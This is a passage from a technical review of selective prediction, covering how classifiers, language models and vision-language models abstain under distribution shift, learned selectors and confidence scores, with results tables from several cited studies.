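The gap widened on data from the new hospital, and it also widened on CIFAR-10 as the corruption became more severe. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention no longer separates out the easy inputs and that the classifiers become confidently wrong.

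The first part of this conclusion is plausible but needs more evidence. Shifts also make a classifier less accurate, which widens the gap even if the score ranks answers as well as before. One way to separate these effects is to measure the AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the classifier's accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot note that other researchers recommend this measure, but that it can favour a system with lower selective accuracy.

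Their curves can't test the claim about confident mistakes, because that claim concerns the threshold. If a shift lowered every confidence score without changing the ranking, the curve would stay the same, but a system with a fixed threshold would abstain more often. To find out which failure a developer would face, an experiment has to fix the threshold on source data and report coverage and error rate on the shifted data, as Pugnana and colleagues did for coverage on noise.

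### Correcting the threshold after a shift

The right correction depends on what the developer knows about the new inputs. A developer who has only unlabelled inputs can recompute the percentile to restore the target coverage. This suits a clinic whose staff can review only a fixed number of scans, but it doesn't control the error rate, as the mixture example showed.

Rabanser and Papernot suggest using a statistical test to check whether new inputs differ from the source inputs, then correcting for the difference with methods such as importance weighting. They don't test these remedies in their experiments. Importance weighting weights each held-out example by the density of new inputs at that point divided by the density of source inputs. The weighted examples then stand in for a sample of the new inputs.

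Suppose 800 of 1,000 held-out answers above the threshold are for daytime photographs, with a 5% error rate, and 200 are for night-time ones, with a 20% error rate. The overall error rate is 8%. If the two kinds become equally common among the answered images, each daytime photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each night-time one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The developer should then expect the weighted error rate, 12.5%, and may have to raise the threshold. This estimate is less precise because it relies more on the 200 night-time photographs. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the weighted sample is about as precise as 640 unweighted examples.

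Importance weighting requires covariate shift and a held-out set that contains every kind of input the system will meet. If the held-out set has no infrared images, reweighting it cannot give the classifier's error rate on them. The weights also depend on an estimated density ratio, which is least reliable where one of the two distributions has few examples.

A developer can avoid these assumptions by using labels from the new distribution. For a threshold chosen in advance, the binomial bound gives the number of answers to check. Establishing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5% takes 59 randomly chosen answers if all are right, or 153 if three are wrong. Trying several thresholds on the same labels requires a stricter test at each, as in SGR.

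Such a check is valid only for the mixture of inputs that the labelled answers came from. In the earlier example, if 90% of inputs came from the source during the check, the system would pass a 90% accuracy requirement with enough labels. The same system would fail that requirement once the source share fell below 75%.

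## Learned abstention in language and vision-language models

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a developer can check its answers automatically and use its top probability as a confidence score. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A vision-language model does the same, but takes images as well as text. Free-text answers are harder to grade, and the model's confidence in them is harder to measure.

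Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, give the example of a model that answers "vitamin C" instead of "vitamin K" when asked which vitamin helps regulate blood clotting. They count an answer as right if its Rouge-L score is above 0.7. Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. By the usual formula, "it is vitamin K" would score only 0.67 and count as wrong. Chen and colleagues tolerate such mistakes because they consider accepting a wrong answer worse than rejecting a right one. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, instead grade answers with a strong language model, which they report agrees well with human graders. In both cases the selector learns from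 the grades, so it also learns the grader's mistakes.

Confidence is harder to measure when a model writes its own answer, because a correct answer can have many phrasings and the model divides its probability among them. Longer answers also get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a ten-token answer 0.35. Averaging over tokens corrects for length but not for phrasing. Kapoor and colleagues tested confidence scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. With multiple-choice answers, the top probability separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, especially for better models. When the models wrote their own answers, the per-token score was generally a poor guide to correctness, even for the better models.

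It is also unclear which inputs are out-of-distribution for a model trained on a large part of the web. Researchers usually treat a dataset as out-of-distribution if none of the rejector's graded examples came from it, although the main model may have been trained on similar text.

Learned selectors for these models take three main forms. A head or probe is a small network that takes the main model's internal activations as input. In fine-tuned self-evaluation, the developer trains the model to output a word such as "correct" or "wrong" after its own answer. An external calibrator, like Kamath and colleagues' random forest, uses only what is visible from outside the model, such as its probabilities.

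### A selector for questions about images

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of abstention in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image. Such models can help people with visual impairments, who often can't check the answers themselves.

Their dataset, VQA v2, has ten human answers to each question. A model's answer gets full credit if it matches at least four of them, 0.9 if it matches three, 0.6 if it matches two and 0.3 if it matches one. Risk is 1 minus the average credit on the questions that the model answers.

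The selector is a small network that takes as input the main model's representations of the image, the question, the two combined and the answer. Whitehead and colleagues froze the main model and trained the selector on 86,000 held-out questions to predict the credit for each answer. The table gives the percentage of about 106,000 test questions that CLIP-ViL, their most accurate main model, could answer at each level of risk. Vector scaling is a calibration method that adjusts each answer's logit separately.

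| Score | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 6.8 | 34.1 | 54.0 | 82.3 |
| Softmax response after vector scaling | 12.4 | 36.0 | 54.0 | 82.5 |
| Learned selector | 15.7 | 37.9 | 55.8 | 82.7 |
| Best possible ranking | 65.7 | 71.9 | 77.8 | 87.5 |

The selector more than doubled coverage at 1% risk but made almost no difference at 20%. Vector scaling achieved about two thirds of the gain at 1% risk without using any internal representations.

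Partial credit lowers the best possible coverage. With an accuracy of 70%, a model whose answers were all fully right or fully wrong could reach 70.7% coverage at 1% risk. CLIP-ViL could reach only 65.7%, because some of its credit came from partly right answers.

Predicting the amount of credit also worked better than predicting whether the answer was right, giving 12.9% coverage instead of 6.5% at 1% risk on the validation questions. With a selector that read only the question, the model could answer 76% of questions at 20% risk but almost none at 1%. The wording of a question therefore indicates roughly how hard it is, but at a strict risk limit the selector also needs the image and the answer.

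### Correctness labels from peer models

The held-out questions could have made the main model more accurate if it had been trained on them. In *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) train the main model on all the data by using a form of cross-fitting, called Learning from Your Peers, to label examples for the selector. They divide about 530,000 questions into ten parts, with no image in more than one part, and train ten peer models, each on all but one part. Each peer answers the questions in the part left out of its training, and the scores for those answers become the selector's labels. The selector's inputs are the main model's representations.

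They tested the method on VQA v2 and on mixtures with AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to make existing models fail. The table gives coverage at 1% risk for CLIP-ViL and the more accurate OFA-Large. In the row for held-out answers, the main model trained on the smaller set.

| Score | CLIP-ViL, VQA v2 | CLIP-ViL, 10% AdVQA | OFA-Large, VQA v2 | OFA-Large, 10% AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 5.5 | 2.6 | 16.3 | 1.3 |
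| Selector, grades on held-out answers | 15.8 | 12.7 | 30.9 | 23.5 |
| Selector, grades on the main model's training answers | 6.5 | 3.0 | 31.5 | 22.7 |
| Selector, grades on peers' answers | 18.4 | 15.2 | 32.9 | 25.4 |

For CLIP-ViL, a selector trained on the model's answers to questions from its own training set was barely better than softmax response. CLIP-ViL's accuracy was 87% on those questions but only 71% on the test questions, so the selector had seen too few of the mistakes the model makes on new questions. This training method worked much better for the OFA models. OFA-Base, a smaller version of OFA-Large, also had a smaller gap, with 83% accuracy on training questions and 75% on test questions.

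Training ten peer models takes a lot of compute, but two worked almost as well. With OFA-Base, coverage at 1% risk was 27.6% with two peers and 27.7% with ten. Dancette and colleagues point out that OFA-Base was nearly as accurate when trained on half of the data, so models with less pretraining may need more peers.

Coverage at 1% risk can be unstable, because a few confident mistakes use up the whole error allowance. For OFA-Base with softmax response, this coverage rose from 3.5% to 14.9% when the training set grew by a fifth, while accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Coverage at 5% risk rose from 45.6% to 46.2%. In these experiments, only OFA-Large's results were averaged over several runs, so differences of a point or two for the other models mean little.

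Dancette and colleagues also trained OFA-Base and its selector jointly, on the sum of their losses. Coverage at 1% risk fell from 26.6% to 16.0%, although OFA-Base was about as accurate as before. Freezing OFA-Base and training the selector further raised coverage to 24.4%. They suggest that the selector struggles to learn while both its inputs and its targets keep changing. The experiment does not test SelectiveNet, whose selection head also changes how much the classifier learns from each example.

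### Known unfamiliar questions did not help

Adding AdVQA questions hurt softmax response far more than it hurt the learned selector, even though the selector had never trained on them. With 10% AdVQA questions, OFA-Large could answer about 650 of 50,000 questions at 1% risk using softmax response, and about 12,700 using the selector with peer grades.

Dancette and colleagues then tried Kamath and colleagues' approach of adding known out-of-distribution data to the selector's training set. They used OK-VQA, which has similar images but questions that require outside knowledge, and VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from visually impaired people using smartphones. The table shows the results for OFA-Base on mixtures with AdVQA, where "area" is the area under the risk-coverage curve multiplied by 100.

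| Selector's training data | 10% AdVQA, coverage at 5% risk | 10% AdVQA, area | 50% AdVQA, coverage at 5% risk | 50% AdVQA, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 only | 41.6% | 9.34 | 16.0% | 18.97 |
| + OK-VQA and VizWiz | 41.1% | 9.36 | 14.9% | 19.08 |
| + OK-VQA | 42.3% | 9.17 | 15.4% | 18.86 |

They conclude that the known data made the selector worse, but the differences are too small to support that, and OK-VQA alone slightly reduced the area on both mixtures. Still, the known data brought no clear benefit, unlike in Kamath and colleagues' experiment. Adding outlier scores to the selector's inputs made no real difference either.

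One likely reason is that AdVQA has few simple cues. Its images come from the same collection as those in VQA v2, so it has nothing like the difference in passage length that helped Kamath and colleagues' calibrator. Tests with VizWiz as the unfamiliar data support this explanation. A selector trained only on VQA v2 could answer 9.3% of the test questions at 1% risk when half of them came from VizWiz, but only 2.7% when half came from AdVQA. It did better with VizWiz even though the reported accuracies imply that OFA-Base got only about a fifth of those questions right, compared with about two fifths of the AdVQA ones. Presumably, the mistakes on VizWiz were easier to recognise.

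All of these coverage figures assume the best threshold for the test mixture. Dancette and colleagues also tested the systems with a threshold set on VQA v2, using a measure from Whitehead and colleagues. It gives up to 1 point for an answer that is at least partly correct, deducts 100 points for a completely wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. Once a third of the questions came from AdVQA, every method scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

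### Predicting whether a language model knows the answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a head to estimate P(IK), the probability that a language model knows the answer to a question. The head makes this estimate before the model answers. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, the question appeared 20 times in the training data with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They fine-tuned the whole model along with the head.

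The share of a model's sampled answers that are correct isn't always a measure of its knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues mention a request to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random from that range would be right about three quarters of the time.

They tested the head on four kinds of question absent from its training: arithmetic, LAMBADA (filling in a missing word), writing Python functions and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). They trained another version on every task except GSM8K. The table gives two measures for their largest model (52 billion parameters). AUROC measures ranking, and 0.5 is chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25.

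| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on TriviaQA | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

A head trained only on TriviaQA ranked arithmetic questions well but did poorly on LAMBADA, where its AUROC was 0.25 lower than that of a version trained on LAMBADA. It also gave nearly all LAMBADA questions a low P(IK), the predicted probability that the model knows the answer, so its Brier score was worse than that of a constant prediction of 0.5. With a threshold set on TriviaQA, the model would have refused almost every LAMBADA question.

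GSM8K is the most useful row because neither version of the head was trained on it. Training on four tasks instead of one raised AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752. This is direct evidence that training on a wider range of questions can help with a new kind of question, although arithmetic, one of the four tasks, is closely related to GSM8K and may account for much of the improvement. The extra tasks didn't solve the threshold problem. Kadavath and colleagues found that the head trained only on TriviaQA was mostly underconfident on GSM8K, while the one trained on four tasks was overconfident.

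The head also responded to information in the prompt. Its P(IK) for an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article containing the answer. Hints for GSM8K problems also raised P(IK), though misleading hints raised it less than good ones.

### Training a model to grade its own answer

P(IK) is limited as a selector because it is the same for every answer to a question. If a model sometimes writes "vitamin K" and sometimes "vitamin C", a selector can accept one and refuse the other only if its score also depends on the answer.

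Chen and colleagues' method, ASPIRE, trains such a score. It keeps the language model frozen and learns two soft prompts, short sequences of vectors that the model processes like words. The first improves the model's answers on a particular dataset. The developer then generates ten likely answers to each training question, grades them and trains the second prompt so that the model outputs "correct" or "wrong" after each answer. The ten answers include less likely ones, so the developer gets wrong answers even to questions that the model has learned to answer correctly.

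The final score combines the learned probability of "correct" with the answer's average probability per token:

score = 0.75 · log(per-token probability) + 0.25 · log P(correct)

An answer with a per-token probability of 0.8 and a 50% chance of being correct scores −0.34. Another with a per-token probability of 0.7 and a 90% chance of being correct scores −0.29, so it ranks higher despite its lower per-token probability.

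The table gives AUROC as a percentage for the language model OPT-2.7B. The methods in all rows rank the same answers. Semantic entropy samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, without training | 51.0 | 56.3 | 49.5 |
| Per-token probability | 74.2 | 81.7 | 75.7 |
| Semantic entropy | 74.6 | 81.6 | 76.5 |
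| Learned P(correct) alone | 76.1 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| ASPIRE | 80.3 | 84.4 | 82.6 |

Without training, this small model could hardly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Training made its self-evaluation useful, but on TriviaQA it still did worse than per-token probability alone. Combining the two worked best on all three datasets. However, Chen and colleagues trained and tested the system on the same dataset each time, so the results don't show how it would do on unfamiliar questions.

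Kapoor and colleagues aimed for a score that works across datasets. They drew about 20,000 training questions from 16 benchmarks and compared a probe on frozen features with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model so that its features can change. The probe beat the untrained scores on multiple-choice MMLU, but good results on free-text answers required LoRA. Penalising the model for moving too far from its original predictions reduced calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

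They report that about 1,000 graded examples are enough to beat the untrained scores, and that the trained score generalises to new types of question. The variety of their training data may partly explain this, as it seems to for P(IK).

How well a probe seems to transfer depends on what it is compared with. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reads the model's activations at the tokens that contain the exact answer, such as "vitamin K" in a longer sentence. Probes trained on the same kind of question they were tested on had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.96 at the last of these tokens, where 0.5 is chance. Scores calculated from the token probabilities or logits were between 0.48 and 0.76. When the paper tests probes on datasets they weren't trained on, it compares them with both chance and a logit-based score. The comparison with the logit-based score matters more to a developer, because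 a transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.60 is better than chance but useless if an untrained score reaches 0.65. Kadavath and colleagues' transfer results don't include such a baseline.

### Difficulty and self-knowledge

A selector trained on a model's mistakes may learn which questions are hard for models in general rather than which ones this model would get wrong. Kadavath and colleagues tested this using two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. They fitted a P(IK) head to each and looked at the TriviaQA questions that only one of the two models answered correctly.

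| | Questions only model A got right | Questions only model B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) from A's head | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) from B's head | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each head gave higher values to the questions that its own model could answer, but only by about six points. In a second test, both models were fine-tuned to predict which questions the other could answer. Model B predicted which questions A could answer as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. Model A was slightly worse than B at predicting which questions B could answer, at 0.846 compared with 0.872.

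Kapoor and colleagues also found that capable models can learn to predict another model's mistakes without access to its internals. This suggests that much of what these selectors learn is how difficult the question is. It would also explain why peer grades work in visual question answering, since the peers' mistakes resemble the final model's. But a selector based on general difficulty will refuse hard questions that its own model can answer.

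### Removing frames from a video

A question can also become harder because the model has less evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google vision-language model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first with 15 to 18 frames of each video and then with only six. The model gave a confidence number with each answer, and the system abstained when this number was below a fixed threshold, without using a learned selector.

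| | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no confidence threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Average confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate at that threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

The median confidence was 0.9 in both cases. Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't detect when it lacks evidence, because removing two thirds of the frames lowered its average confidence by only 3%. But confidence should match the chance of a right answer, not the number of frames. The error rate rose by 3.8 points and average confidence fell by 2.8, which is a fairly close match. The fixed threshold also worked as intended, since the system answered fewer questions at the same error rate.

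Another of Ortiz's tests supports the conclusion better. In this test, confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer letter. When the model saw six frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but average confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The drop in accuracy is about 15 questions, so measuring the mismatch precisely would require a larger test.

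### Questions that have no answer

Any model can only guess when a question asks about an event in the missing half of a video, rests on a false premise, or has an answer nobody knows. Weak and strong models alike should abstain on these questions. On an answerable question, a weak model should abstain if it would get the answer wrong, but a better model that can answer correctly should do so.

A selector trained on graded answers can learn to refuse unanswerable questions if its training data contain them, because every definite answer to them counts as wrong. If every training question has an answer, the selector may not learn to refuse unanswerable ones from ordinary mistakes alone. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator, for example, was hardly better than softmax response at recognising the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

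*Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) fine-tunes Llama 2 models to answer questions that have known answers and to express uncertainty about the others, explaining why the answer may be unknown. The training labels mark whether a question has a known answer, not whether the model knows it. A model could therefore learn the labels perfectly and still give a wrong answer to a question whose answer is known.

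A system can also treat "not enough evidence" as an answer distinct from abstention. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, do this for scientific claims. Their system breaks a claim into conditions and compares each with the available evidence, using a language model trained to recognise contradiction and support. It then chooses "supports", "refutes" or "not enough evidence", but abstains if its confidence in that result is below a threshold.

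The system's confidence score partly undoes the separation between a "not enough evidence" verdict and abstention. For each essential condition of a claim, it takes the absolute difference between the strongest support and the strongest contradiction, and then uses the largest difference. If a claim has one essential condition with a support score of 0.05 and a contradiction score of 0.03, the system correctly returns "not enough evidence", but its confidence is only 0.02, so almost any threshold will make it abstain. The score measures how strongly the evidence points one way, not the chance that the result is right. A calibrator fitted to graded results could correct this if its training data count "not enough evidence" as right when the evidence is missing.
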